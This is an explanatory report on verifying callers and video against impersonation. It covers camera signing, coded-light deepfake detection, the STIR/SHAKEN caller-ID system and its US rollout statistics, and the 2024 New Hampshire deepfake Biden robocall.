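Even a signature that reaches Ben intact may have been added after the video was faked. An impostor can use a virtual camera to feed a live face swap into a calling app. If the app signs that video, Ben receives a valid signature on a false face, without the impostor having to break any cryptography. The signature correctly shows which device sent the video, which could expose an impostor who is not using Anna's laptop, but it doesn't show where the pictures came from.

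Signing video inside the camera would block virtual cameras if the app refused unsigned video. *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype camera module that produces the proof of authenticity itself, so even an attacker who controls the device's operating system cannot substitute other footage beforehand. Most webcams have no such module. The app also crops and compresses the picture and may blur the background, so it would have to prove that it had made only those changes.

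A valid signature shows only which camera or publisher signed a video, not that the scene was real. Even a perfect signing camera will sign a deepfake filmed from a good enough screen. C2PA's specification allows for a depth map, which could help distinguish a flat display from a room. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* stresses that C2PA was never meant to determine authenticity and criticises its advocates for sometimes suggesting that it does.

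Coded lighting ties a video to the place where someone filmed it, whichever camera they used. In *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) made lamps flicker in a secret, random-looking pattern too faint for people to notice. Anyone who knows a lamp's pattern can extract from a recording a rough image of the scene as lit by that lamp alone. If a forger has altered part of the recording, that part no longer matches the rough image. A forger who knows about the method still has to fake both the recording and the rough image consistently without knowing the pattern.

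*Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures* (Schwartz, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes equipment at a live event that condenses the speaker's identity and facial movements into 150 bits and secures them cryptographically. The equipment transmits this message through invisible changes in the lighting, at more than 200 bits a second. A checker later compares the message with the face in the video. In the paper's experiments, the system detected all the falsified videos.

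Both systems protect a speech or an interview, where an honest organiser controls the lighting, but on a video call the person under suspicion controls it. Gerstner and Farid (2022), in *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, therefore used the caller's screen as the light source, changing its colour and looking for the same change on the caller's face. This method tests the live face and needs no signature.

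## How caller ID is signed: STIR/SHAKEN

On ordinary calls, US phone companies sign the caller's number rather than the audio. Under STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts vouches for the number, and the company that delivers the call checks who vouched for it. Federal rules require phone companies to use the system on their internet-based networks, with some exemptions.

### Why the number was easy to falsify

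On a traditional landline, the local exchange fills in the caller's number. On a mobile call, the phone company works it out from the SIM card. Ordinary subscribers have little chance to change the number in either case, but *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, 2023) describes two easier ways to do it. A business can set its office switchboard to send a different number, which the exchange usually accepts. On an internet call, the caller's software writes the number into the "From" line of the message that sets up the call, and the user can enter any number. Once the first company lets the number through, the companies that carry the call onward don't check it.

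Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig (2014), in *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements*, explain that this trust worked while carriers were few, easy to identify and within reach of the law. Internet telephony then let many other firms act as phone companies, some of them outside the country whose numbers they used. Carriers had a separate field for passing a caller's number to one another, but it carried no cryptographic proof, so it was only as reliable as the least trustworthy company in the group.

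A ban on altered numbers would not solve the problem, because people who spoof numbers to commit fraud are already breaking the law. It would also apply to honest callers, such as a doctor who rings a patient from a personal mobile and wants the office number to appear, or a call centre that displays the number of the company it works for.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, had already tried a design that signed the caller's address together with the whole body of the set-up message. Equipment at the borders between networks often rewrites parts of that message, such as the internet address for the audio, and any such change broke the signature. The certificates also covered internet domains, so they could not show who had the right to a phone number.

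The IETF started again with a working group called Secure Telephone Identity Revisited, or STIR. The IETF's *Secure Telephone Identity Threat Model* identifies number impersonation as the main enabler of robocalls and voice phishing. The new design signs little more than the caller's and recipient's phone numbers and the time, so equipment at network borders can change the rest of the message without breaking the signature.

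Two industry groups, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS) and the SIP Forum, then wrote SHAKEN, the rules phone companies follow to apply the IETF's design. ATIS's *Interoperability Standards between Next Generation Networks*, approved in December 2016, lists uses for SHAKEN, including reducing illegitimate spoofing, tracing calls and supplying information to spam detectors.

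### One call from start to finish

Suppose Riverside Clinic, whose number is 215-555-0121, calls Anna on 215-555-0131. The clinic's phone system logs in to its phone company and sends a request to call Anna, with the clinic's number as the caller ID. The company recognises the login, confirms in its records that it assigned this number to the clinic, and chooses attestation level A, the highest of three.

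The company's software then builds a PASSporT, a short piece of text that records both numbers, the time and the attestation level. The standard fixes the order of the fields and the use of spaces so that both companies work from the same text. The software signs the text with the company's secret key and puts the result in the "Identity" line of the call set-up message. *Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Peterson, Jennings and colleagues, 2018) forbids signing a message whose date is stale and recommends a limit of 60 seconds.

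Any companies in the middle should pass the token on unchanged. When the call reaches Anna's phone company, its software fetches the signing company's certificate from a web address in the token. It checks that an approved certification authority issued the certificate and that nobody has revoked it. Then it uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature.

Finally, the software compares the two numbers and the time in the token with those in the set-up message. Without this step, a fraudster could reuse the clinic's token in their own call. The signature would still be valid, but the token contains Anna's number, so it would not match a call to anyone else. The time prevents the fraudster from using it on Anna the next day.

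Anna's company now knows which company signed the call and at what level. It can use this to decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam, and it may show on her screen that the number passed. A failed check does not in itself end the call. Under ATIS's 2016 standard, companies were to complete every call unless the person called had chosen to block it, but regulators have since required or allowed blocking in some cases.

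### What the token contains

The sample below comes from *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension* (Wendt and Barnes, 2026), a draft revision of the standard for SHAKEN tokens. The first four fields describe the token, and the other five describe the call.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| alg | ES256 | Signature method |
| typ | passport | Type of token |
| ppt | shaken | Extension that adds the attestation level and the origin code |
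| x5u | A web address | Where to fetch the signing company's certificate |
| attest | A | Attestation level |
| dest | 12155550131 | Number called |
| iat | 1443208345 | Time, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 25 September 2015, 19:12:25 UTC) |
| orig | 12155550121 | Calling number |
| origid | 123e4567-e89b-12d3-a456-426655440000 | Origin code, which the signing company can match to a customer or an entry point in its network |

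The origin code supports traceback, the process of following a suspect call to its source. Wendt and Barnes recommend a new code for every call. If a company used the same code for every call through a particular gateway, recipients could link those calls and perhaps work out where the callers were.

Anna's company can check the numbers and the time against the set-up message. It has nothing to check the attestation level against, so it can confirm only that the signing company wrote "A".

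Anyone who handles the token can read it. *PASSporT* (Wendt and Peterson, 2018), the token standard, specifies a signature, which reveals changes to the text without hiding it. The token looks scrambled in transit because the software encodes it in a limited set of characters, but anyone can reverse that encoding without a key. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, suggests otherwise in its proposed rules from May 2026. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the first company as "encrypting" information into the PASSporT and the last one as using a public key to "decrypt" it.

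Wendt and Peterson require all software to support ES256, a signature method based on the elliptic curve P-256. ES256 is secure only while nobody can work out a company's secret key from its public key. The "alg" field lets a token name a different method, and a future version of the standard can change the required one. Switching would take time, because companies must be able to check the new signatures before anyone can rely on them. A set-up message can hold more than one Identity line, so a company could perhaps send both an old and a new signature during the change. The FCC might also have to act, because it requires only the versions of the SHAKEN standards in force at each company's original deadline, unless its staff order an update.

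### The three attestation levels

A company may give a call level A, or full attestation, only if it meets three conditions, which the FCC takes from the SHAKEN standard:

- It is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-based phone network.
- It has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify that customer.
- It has established a verified association between the customer and the calling number.

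Level B, or partial attestation, means the company meets the first two conditions but not the third. Level C, or gateway attestation, applies when the company has no relationship with whoever started the call, for example because the call arrived from abroad. A company may also use C for any other call that does not qualify for A or B.

When Anna calls from her own mobile, her phone company can sign the call at A because it issued both her SIM card and her number. If the clinic gets its number from one phone company but makes its calls through a cheaper one, the cheaper company would normally sign at B. It knows the clinic but did not assign the number, so it could not confirm that the number is genuine, even though it is.

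It can also be unclear who the "customer" is. If the clinic buys its service from a reseller, the company that signs its calls may know only the reseller. There may also be a chain of resellers between the signing company and the caller. The FCC calls both situations a "knowledge gap" and believes fraudsters use it to hide who they are.

The third condition leaves the most room for interpretation. The standard by Wendt and Barnes (2019) gives a subscriber's account with a specific SIM card as a typical verified association. However, the SHAKEN standard leaves it "up to service provider policy" what gives a customer the right to use a number, and relies on companies to check carefully to protect their reputations. The FCC believes some read this too broadly.

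The FCC's May proposals named two acceptable ways to establish the association. Either the signing company assigned the number itself, or its customer presents a "delegate certificate" from the company that did. In the clinic's case, the first company could issue a delegate certificate for the clinic's number, and the cheaper company could then sign the clinic's calls at A. The proposals were evidently still under discussion in September, when the Oregon Department of Justice (2026) published a letter to the FCC about them.

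### Who is allowed to sign

Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so a signature is useful only if the recipient can find out whose key made it. STIR/SHAKEN relies on three kinds of organisation for this. The Governance Authority, which the industry set up under ATIS in 2018, writes the rules and chooses a Policy Administrator. The administrator, currently iconectiv, approves the certification authorities and decides which phone companies may apply to them. The certification authorities, of which there were 11 in April 2026, issue the certificates.

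A phone company first asks iconectiv for a Service Provider Code (SPC) token, a digital permit that it shows to a certification authority to get a certificate. Certificates expire, so the company has to show a valid token again to renew them. Unlike a PASSporT, the SPC token is not sent with calls.

To qualify, the company needs an official company number and a current revenue form on file with the FCC. It must also appear in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies describe how they keep illegal calls off their networks. iconectiv's *Secure Telephone Identity (STI) Service Provider Methods and Procedures* (2026) gives an expected application review time of two to three business days. The annual fee for 2026 ranges from $450 to $97,500, depending on revenue, according to the 2025 report of the Governance Authority (STI-GA).

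A phone company may hire a contractor to sign its calls, but the company must choose the attestation levels itself, and the calls must be signed with the company's certificate. Before the FCC imposed the certificate rule in 2024, a contractor could use its own certificate. More than 550 companies joined the system in 2025, bringing the total to over 1,900.

These entry requirements confirm that a company has registered with the right bodies. The FCC objects that they don't check whether the company is a legitimate business, and has proposed that the Governance Authority investigate applicants more closely.

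Most expulsions have been for administrative reasons. In 2025, iconectiv revoked the permits of 99 participants for unpaid fees and another 99 for missing revenue data, and it later reinstated 60 of them. Seven companies faced revocation after the FCC deleted their database entries. According to the FCC, the Governance Authority has never permanently revoked a permit on its own initiative for improper attestation. The authority told the FCC that it had raised complaints with some companies, which then corrected the problem and kept or regained their permits.

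### What the signature cannot prove

An impostor who uses a cloned voice on their own number can correctly get an A attestation, because the phone company knows its customer and assigned the number. Nothing in the process examines the voice. A PASSporT can include fingerprints of the keys that encrypt the audio, which would help expose someone who replaced the audio stream in transit. But if the caller's own software produces the cloned voice, the fingerprints tie that voice to the number just as they would a real one.

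Neither the clinic nor Anna holds a key. The IETF's design allows a caller's own device to sign, but SHAKEN has phone companies sign instead. A dishonest company could therefore sign a call in the clinic's name without the clinic's involvement. Anna sees only what her phone company chooses to display.

A call also loses its signature when it passes through a gateway to non-IP equipment, the older part of the phone network. If a second gateway later returns the call to an internet-based network, it writes a new set-up message using whatever number it received. Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig point out that this gateway cannot verify whether the number is authentic. The clinic's call may therefore leave with an A and reach Anna's company with a C or no signature, as a fraudster's call might.

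Wang and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that STIR/SHAKEN "does not authenticate any caller ID". The secret key belongs to a phone company, so a valid signature proves which company signed. The recipient still has to trust that company about whether the caller may use the number, and the company may not know. For example, a customer of an internet calling service might want to display a mobile number that another company issued. Wang and colleagues add that impersonation of phone companies, which the signature does prevent, may never have been a major problem.

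The STI-GA report defends the system on other grounds. Each signature identifies the company where the call originated, which makes traceback faster, and the authority writes that STIR/SHAKEN "was never meant to be a silver bullet" against illegal robocalls. The faster traceback is plausible because, without signatures, investigators have to ask each carrier in turn to look up the call by the number dialled and the time. With a signature, they can go straight to the company that signed, which can use the origin code to look for the source.

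ATIS's 2016 standard already listed traceback as a purpose, so the authority did not invent this defence afterwards. But the SIP Forum's *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (2016) also listed "end-to-end cryptographic authentication and verification" of telephone identity as a purpose. Wang and colleagues are right that the design does not achieve this, because the cryptography covers only the link between the two phone companies. Faster tracing may deter fraudsters and help catch them, but it comes too late for someone who has already sent money to a cloned voice. To protect that person during the call, the signing company has to avoid giving an A to any number it has not checked.

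## The United States rollout: coverage, false attestations and incentives

Congress ordered US phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN in 2019. In August 2026, nearly half the calls in a monthly industry count still arrived unsigned, and the companies that signed the highest share of robocalls gave most of their calls an A, the highest attestation level. Old equipment explains part of this, and incentives explain much of the rest, because the company that pays to sign a call is often not the one whose customer benefits.

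### The mandate and its exceptions

The TRACED Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, directed the FCC to make phone companies use STIR/SHAKEN on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. For the older, non-IP parts, it required only "reasonable measures" towards an effective way to authenticate calls. It also let the FCC postpone the deadline for companies that would otherwise face undue hardship.

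The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) lists the postponements. Companies with 100,000 or fewer lines got two extra years, until June 2023. The FCC later found that small companies without their own network equipment were a likely source of illegal robocalls, and shortened their extension by a year, to June 2022. Two companies asked for individual extensions, and the FCC refused both.

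Two hardship extensions remain, one for small companies whose customers call by satellite and one for companies that cannot get the SPC token they need to obtain a certificate. FCC staff found that 105 filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database, about 1 per cent of the total, claimed the second extension. Many did not fully explain why the company could not get a token.

The exception for non-IP equipment, which Congress wrote into the Act, matters far more. It lasts until a way to authenticate calls on older networks is "reasonably available". Until then, according to the FCC, a company must either upgrade to IP or prove that it is taking part in industry efforts to develop such a method. A company can therefore comply for years without authenticating any calls on its older equipment.

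Companies that don't control the network equipment needed for signing, including many resellers, are also exempt. This partly explains why the database held more than 11,000 filings in July 2026 (FCC, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2026), while only about 1,900 companies had permission to sign at the end of 2025.

### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and stopping robocalls, publishes monthly statistics on the calls its customers receive from other phone companies. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) reports that 38 per cent of these calls arrived signed, the lowest share in 18 months. The share was 44.4 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* and 54.8 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), the highest the company has recorded.

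The August figures don't quite add up. Calls with an A attestation made up 33.8 per cent of the total, calls with a B 5.7 per cent and calls with a C 8.0 per cent, which comes to only 47.5 per cent. The missing 7.3 points might be calls with faulty tokens, but TransNexus doesn't explain them. In December the shortfall was 2.7 points.

The sample also changed. TransNexus drew its December figures from "well over a hundred" companies, while its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) describes a sample of "hundreds". This matters because signature rates differ greatly between large and small carriers. TNS (2026), which sells call screening and network upgrades, reports that 85 per cent of traffic between seven of the largest US carriers carried a signature in 2025, compared with 17.5 per cent between smaller carriers.

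Suppose 40 per cent of the calls in a sample came from routes between large carriers and 60 per cent from routes between small ones. At TNS's rates, 44.5 per cent of the calls would arrive signed. If the large carriers' share grew to 55 per cent, 54.6 per cent would arrive signed, even if the signing rate on each type of route stayed the same. That increase is almost as large as the one TransNexus recorded between December and August. The mix of routes in TransNexus's sample may have changed much less than this, and some growth in signing is likely because hundreds of companies gained permission to sign in 2025. But the ten-point rise is not a reliable measurement of the whole country.

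Because of the gap between carriers, a missing signature is unusual enough to justify some suspicion on a call between customers of two large carriers, but it is normal on a call between two rural companies.

### How signatures disappear along the route

A signature arrives only if every link between phone companies can carry it. Suppose Riverside Clinic's call to Anna crosses three links, passing through two carriers between the clinic's phone company and hers. If each link has a 90 per cent chance of using IP, the signature has a 73 per cent chance of arriving (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The table gives the results for other routes.

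| Links on the route | 95% of links use IP | 90% of links use IP | 80% of links use IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 4 | 81% | 66% | 41% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |

This simple model treats the links as independent. In practice, old equipment is concentrated in certain companies, so some callers lose their signatures almost every time and others almost never.

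The model also shows that the share of calls that arrive signed isn't enough to identify why the rest don't. Suppose each call crossed three links. If companies signed every call, TransNexus's figure of 54.8 per cent would mean that 82 per cent of links used IP, and the remedy would be to replace equipment. If companies signed only 70 per cent of calls, the same figure would mean that 92 per cent of links used IP, and the remedy would mainly be to make more companies sign.

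In April 2025, the FCC wrote that "as many as 57.2%" of calls that may start with a signature reach their destination without one. It calculated this by subtracting TransNexus's figure for calls that arrived signed, 42.8 per cent, from 100. The result includes calls that never had a signature, so it is at best an upper limit on the share of calls that lose theirs on the way.

When a call leaves the older network, a carrier that signs it again can normally give it only a C attestation. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that all intermediate companies sign unsigned calls they receive from non-IP networks. This would quickly raise the share of signed calls and help investigators find where a call re-entered the IP network, but Anna's company would still not learn whether the clinic had a right to its number.

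### The evidence of false A-level marks

The token does not show whether an A attestation is justified, so outsiders have to look for calls where it is very unlikely to be true. The FCC included several counts of such calls in its May 2026 proposals, mostly from companies and trade groups that had written to it.

TNS examined calls from invalid numbers, which no customer can have the right to use. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A attestation to around 8 per cent of their calls from such numbers, while other carriers gave one to 57 per cent. This is good evidence that false attestations are common outside the largest companies, though the percentages don't show how many calls were involved.

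The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. These calls resemble those of an impostor who clones a bank adviser's voice and spoofs the bank's number. But the count combines the two levels, and a B attestation does not certify the caller's right to use the number.

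According to a letter from Numeracle, a caller-identity company, 48 per cent of illegal calls carry an A attestation, as does 93.4 per cent of the robocall traffic from the companies that sign the most robocalls. The FCC doesn't say who measured these figures. They don't show how many attestations are false, since a fraudster can properly get an A on a rented number.

TNS describes a related trick, the SIM box, which fraudsters use to start calls inside a mobile carrier's network. The box typically holds many SIM cards, and each call displays the number of one of them. The carrier recognises the card and may sign the call with an A attestation. That attestation is arguably correct, since the number belongs to the card, but the person responsible for the call is somewhere else.

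The FCC calls the rules' lack of detail the "primary cause" of improper marks, but in the next paragraph it says the "main driver" is bad actors among the phone companies. Clearer rules would help companies that are confused but do little about dishonest ones. The errors by top-tier carriers look more like confusion or carelessness, since those companies have little to gain from fraud. The much higher rate among other companies could come from unclear rules or bad actors. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave deepfake robocalls an A after relying on its customer's word about the numbers.

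Stricter marking can also harm legitimate callers. Convo, whose relay service lets Deaf people make phone calls through a sign-language interpreter, told the FCC that its users' calls might receive a C-level attestation. Phone companies might then block those calls or label them as spam.

### What an A tells the person called

TransNexus's August 2026 figures give a rough measure of how informative the attestation levels are. The company identified 3.2 per cent of all calls as robocalls, though this figure may cover only signed calls. The rate was 1.6 per cent for calls with an A attestation, 3.8 per cent for B and 7.8 per cent for C.

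An A attestation therefore halves the chance that a call is a robocall, from about one in 31 to one in 63, while a C raises it to about one in 13. A company that screens millions of calls can use this information alongside other evidence, but for Anna, who is deciding whether to trust one caller, it is a small change in an already low risk.

The attestation levels look less impressive when the comparison is reversed. The table below applies the August rates to 100,000 calls and excludes those without a recorded level.

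| Level | Calls | Robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33,800 | 541 |
| B | 5,700 | 217 |
| C | 8,000 | 624 |

In the table, 39 per cent of the 1,382 robocalls have an A. In May 2026 the FCC asked whether stricter rules would make the levels reliable enough for it to forbid phone companies from blocking A-level calls or labelling them as spam. At August's rates, such a ban would have protected about two in five of these robocalls, and it would have made an A more valuable to fraudsters.

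The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A, the highest attestation level, to 71 per cent of the calls they signed. The figure for the whole sample was between 62 and 71 per cent, depending on which of TransNexus's totals one uses, so these ten gave an A at least as often as the sample as a whole. In December 2025 the figure for the top ten had been 88.1 per cent, although the list can change from month to month.

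The signature also identifies the signing company, so a recipient's phone company can judge the call by the signer's record. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* reports that ZipDX, a commenter to the FCC, recommends this approach. An A is reassuring if the signer's calls are rarely robocalls, but not if the signer is one of the ten worst. New companies are harder to judge this way, and fraudsters can move to one when their old company's reputation suffers.

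All these figures concern robocalls, which usually go out in large numbers. Someone who phones one family in a cloned voice doesn't create the pattern that robocall detectors look for, so the halved risk in TransNexus's data is weak evidence about such calls.

### Who pays and who benefits

When the clinic's phone company signs a call, it pays for the software and the certificate, but Anna, another company's customer, gains most. The clinic gains only if Anna's company receives the signature and uses it. If a carrier in the middle has old equipment that doesn't pass the signature on, the clinic's company has spent the money for nothing and can't fix the problem itself.

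Large carriers have more reason to invest because they exchange many calls with one another, so each receives many of the signatures the others send. Small carriers depend more on companies they don't control. INCOMPAS, a trade group for competing carriers, and a partner group complained that only the largest carriers can pass signatures along reliably, so smaller ones can't offer their customers similar protection. This probably reinforces the gap that TNS attributes to slow replacement of old equipment.

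Phone companies commonly charge for each minute or call they carry, so a customer who makes a million robocalls brings in money for the phone company that originates them and for the carriers in between. The harm falls mostly on the people who answer. The FCC estimates that wasted time, nuisance and fraud cost a combined $13.5 billion in 2020.

Competition can weaken attestation even when customers are honest. Suppose the clinic is choosing between two companies to carry its calls, and neither assigned its number. One follows the standard and signs the calls at B, while the other accepts the clinic's word and signs them at A. Since phone companies use attestation levels to decide which calls to block or label as spam, the clinic has a reason to prefer the careless company.

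A company can avoid scrutiny by sending its calls over a non-IP route, which removes the signature that identifies it. TransNexus suspects that some companies do this deliberately to "launder" their identity, but it offers no direct proof. A company could also lose the signature innocently, by choosing a cheap route that runs over old equipment. Groups representing banks and debt collectors, together with a consumer organisation, still asked the FCC to ban the practice. A ban on the route itself would be easier to enforce than one that required proof of intent.

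Permission to sign calls costs little. Most companies pay a fixed share of their revenue, 0.002705% in 2026, according to STI-GA. A company with $100 million in revenue would pay $2,705. These fees keep the system open to small companies, but they don't deter fraudsters, who can treat them as a minor business expense.

Losing permission to sign calls would be a stronger deterrent if companies lost it for misuse more often. Nearly all revocations in the 2025 record followed unpaid fees or missing revenue data. Those failures are easier to prove than a false A-level attestation, which requires evidence about what the company knew. The Governance Authority also depends on funding from the industry it polices, and its board represents the carriers.

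The FCC thinks the authority relies on "an overly formal reporting process" and may be too forgiving. As far as the FCC knows, the authority has never suspended or removed a certification authority, although FCC staff have heard anecdotal reports that some certification authorities issue a disproportionate number of certificates to companies that sign improperly. The FCC asked for better evidence of this.

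Removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database should be a harsher penalty, because other companies are barred from accepting calls directly from a company whose entry the FCC has removed. In December 2024 the FCC ordered more than 2,000 entries removed. STI-GA and its administrator found only 52 possible matches among the companies allowed to sign calls, and some of those companies had a second entry under an affiliate's name or quickly filed a new one.

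The FCC does act when a violation is easy to establish. In November 2026 it cut eight companies off from US networks for failing to answer several traceback requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). Companies have 24 hours to answer such a request.

### What the 2025 certificate rule changed

Any recipient can see whose certificate signed a call, so it is also easy to check whether companies follow the rule that they must sign with their own certificates, not a contractor's.

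Registrations surged as a result. According to STI-GA, at least 550 newcomers joined in 2025, most of them between June and September, compared with just over 100 in all of 2024. Many companies had already been required to sign calls for years, so the new rule's clarity probably mattered more than the requirement itself. People who receive calls cannot check an A-level attestation in the same way.

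Registration did not immediately produce more signed calls. Coverage in TransNexus's sample fell to a low of 38 per cent in September, just as the surge ended. TransNexus blames non-IP routes and suspects that the "laundering" of identities contributed. Some companies may also have stopped using a contractor's certificate before they had their own. A long federal shutdown that autumn then froze new approvals, because the administrator could not check applicants against the FCC's databases. Coverage rose by 4.7 points in November, according to TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025). This fits a temporary gap in certificates, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

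### New rules and proposals

Since early 2025 the FCC has proposed changes at almost every stage of a call, but it has adopted few of them.

| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Authentication on non-IP networks | Proposed |
| December 2025 | Certifications from all internet phone companies with direct access to numbers | Adopted; took effect in March 2026 |
| March 2026 | Certifications from companies that obtain numbers indirectly | Proposed |
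| April 2026 | Detailed identification of customers | Proposed |
| May 2026 | Vetting of upstream companies and stricter attestation | Proposed |
| July 2026 | Tighter control of the Robocall Mitigation Database | Proposed |
| November 2026 | National-security limits on direct access to numbers | Adopted |

In 2025, the FCC asked whether existing authentication methods for older, non-IP phone networks work well enough to require at least one by a fixed date. One family of methods sends the call's authentication token separately over the internet, and the recipient's phone company retrieves it when the call arrives. The companies at both ends of the call have to take part. The exemption for old equipment was still in force in December 2025.

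The FCC considers a complete move to IP the better solution, and the Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet phone companies, has suggested a deadline no earlier than the end of 2028. Rural carriers support the move but object to paying a disproportionate share while larger carriers benefit, according to Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*. Their complaint has some merit, because a rural company's upgrade makes signatures more useful to everyone who exchanges calls with its customers, but the company has fewer subscribers to share the cost. TNS, which sells a hosted service, argues that such services have made upgrading easier.

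A blunter way to force upgrades would be to block unsigned calls. At August's coverage, a general block would have stopped 45 per cent of the calls in TransNexus's sample, including many from honest people whose calls were unsigned only because of their phone company's equipment. At TNS's 2025 rate, it would have stopped more than four in five calls on routes between small carriers. Blocking becomes reasonable only after most honest callers' calls can arrive signed.

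**Upstream vetting.** Under the May 2026 proposal, a carrier would have to collect and verify detailed information from any company that sends it calls, check the company's compliance with FCC rules and monitor its traffic. It would have to refuse service to any company that is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls. Making carriers answer for the business they accept would counter their incentive to carry as many calls as possible. The proposal might also lead cautious carriers to drop small resellers whose honesty is costly to verify.

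The same proposal would require the Governance Authority to get information from call-screening companies and the industry's traceback group, and to report to the FCC every quarter. The FCC also asked whether ten business days is enough time to review evidence of misuse. A dishonest company can sign many calls in that time, and the FCC asked whether the authority should suspend permits immediately in egregious cases.

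**Access to numbers.** A fraudster with a large supply of numbers has less need to spoof, and can abandon each number when people begin to block it. Since 2024, internet phone companies applying for direct access to US numbers have had to certify that they comply with robocall rules and to disclose information relevant to public safety and national security. An FCC order that took effect on 19 March 2026 extended these duties to companies that already had access, according to Roth Jackson's *FCC Adopts Certification Obligations for I-VoIP Providers* (2026). A week later, the FCC (2026) proposed the same duties for companies that get their numbers indirectly.

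On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to end direct access to phone numbers for China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. China's commerce ministry said the decision lacked "any factual basis" (The Straits Times, *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access*, 2026). Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that the new rules also require national-security certifications from new and existing holders of direct access. Before the vote, the FCC said it planned to exclude internet phone companies that use equipment from Huawei or ZTE (The Straits Times, *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access*, 2026).

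Direct access is cheaper for internet phone companies, so losing it is a real penalty. But a company without it may still be able to get numbers from a wholesaler, a gap the March proposal is meant to close. The November rules also include no check on whether a company that has numbers gives honest attestations.

Phone companies already have a general duty to know their customers and keep illegal callers off their networks. The FCC's April 2026 proposal would specify what information they must collect from new and renewing customers, and require them to verify it, keep it and recheck it later. It was still a proposal in July. Better identification would make A- and B-level attestations more credible and give investigators a name when they trace a call to its source.

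Identity checks on phone customers reduce their privacy. Someone who has left a violent partner, or who wants to speak to a journalist in confidence, may have good reasons to keep their name off a phone account. Stored identity records can also leak. In late 2024 the US government said that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, had stolen customers' call records from American phone companies, and the FBI said in 2026 that the threat was "still very much ongoing". A thief who obtained identity documents along with call records could use them to impersonate customers convincingly.

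The FCC could limit the strictest checks to customers who make thousands of calls a day. This would spare most private subscribers and still cover most robocallers, who need to make many calls. It would not cover an impostor who makes a single call with a cloned voice and a prepaid phone.

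## The New Hampshire deepfake robocall of January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of someone who had nothing to do with the call. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put many of the calls onto the network, had signed them with an A attestation. The investigations and lawsuits that followed show in unusual detail how a call can wrongly receive that attestation.

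### The message and the number

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the imitation. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) uses emails, text messages and an interview with him to reconstruct what he did. On the morning of Saturday 20 January, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who was familiar with AI. For $150, the magician made two versions of the recording with the voice service ElevenLabs and sent them back just over an hour later.

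Kramer put the word "malarkey" in the script because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. The message told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in the primary would prevent them from voting then.

Kramer also wanted a New Hampshire number because he thought people there would be more likely to answer it. He found one in a federal election filing. According to Fortune (2024), it was the personal mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The phone account was in her spouse's name, and at least one voter saw that name on the screen.

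Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company, and told it to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening. By 7:12 it had made 9,581 calls. The number of people called is less certain, though Kramer spoke of 5,000. With his permission, the company had added a closing sentence that told listeners to ring Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls. The first person rang her at about 6:17, and she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers by about eight o'clock.

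### How Lingo came to sign the calls

Voice Broadcasting made the calls using equipment from Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed some of the calls to Lingo, which put them onto the public phone network. Lingo's customer was therefore Life, and Lingo was connected to Kramer only through Life and Voice Broadcasting.

The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) reports that Lingo originated 3,978 of the calls and signed them all with A-level attestation. Shortly before the FCC released the notice, Lingo raised its count to 13,235, more than the total Life had reported. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out of its calculations. The notice does not identify which companies originated the rest of the 9,581 calls or how they signed them.

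Lingo gave an A to calls from numbers it had itself assigned to the customer. Life also bought a service that let it display numbers from other phone companies. For those, Lingo gave an A if the customer certified that it would identify its own customers and that it had "a verified association with the telephone number used for the call". Life had certified this in July 2021, on a one-page check-box form Lingo had drafted.

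The form covered any number Life might use later, so it was not evidence that anyone had a right to use Sullivan's number. Lingo's past research on Life and 16 years of its calling patterns could show only that Life was an established customer. Lingo did nothing more to check whether Life's customers had a right to use the number. Since it had established only who Life was, B would have been the accurate attestation level.

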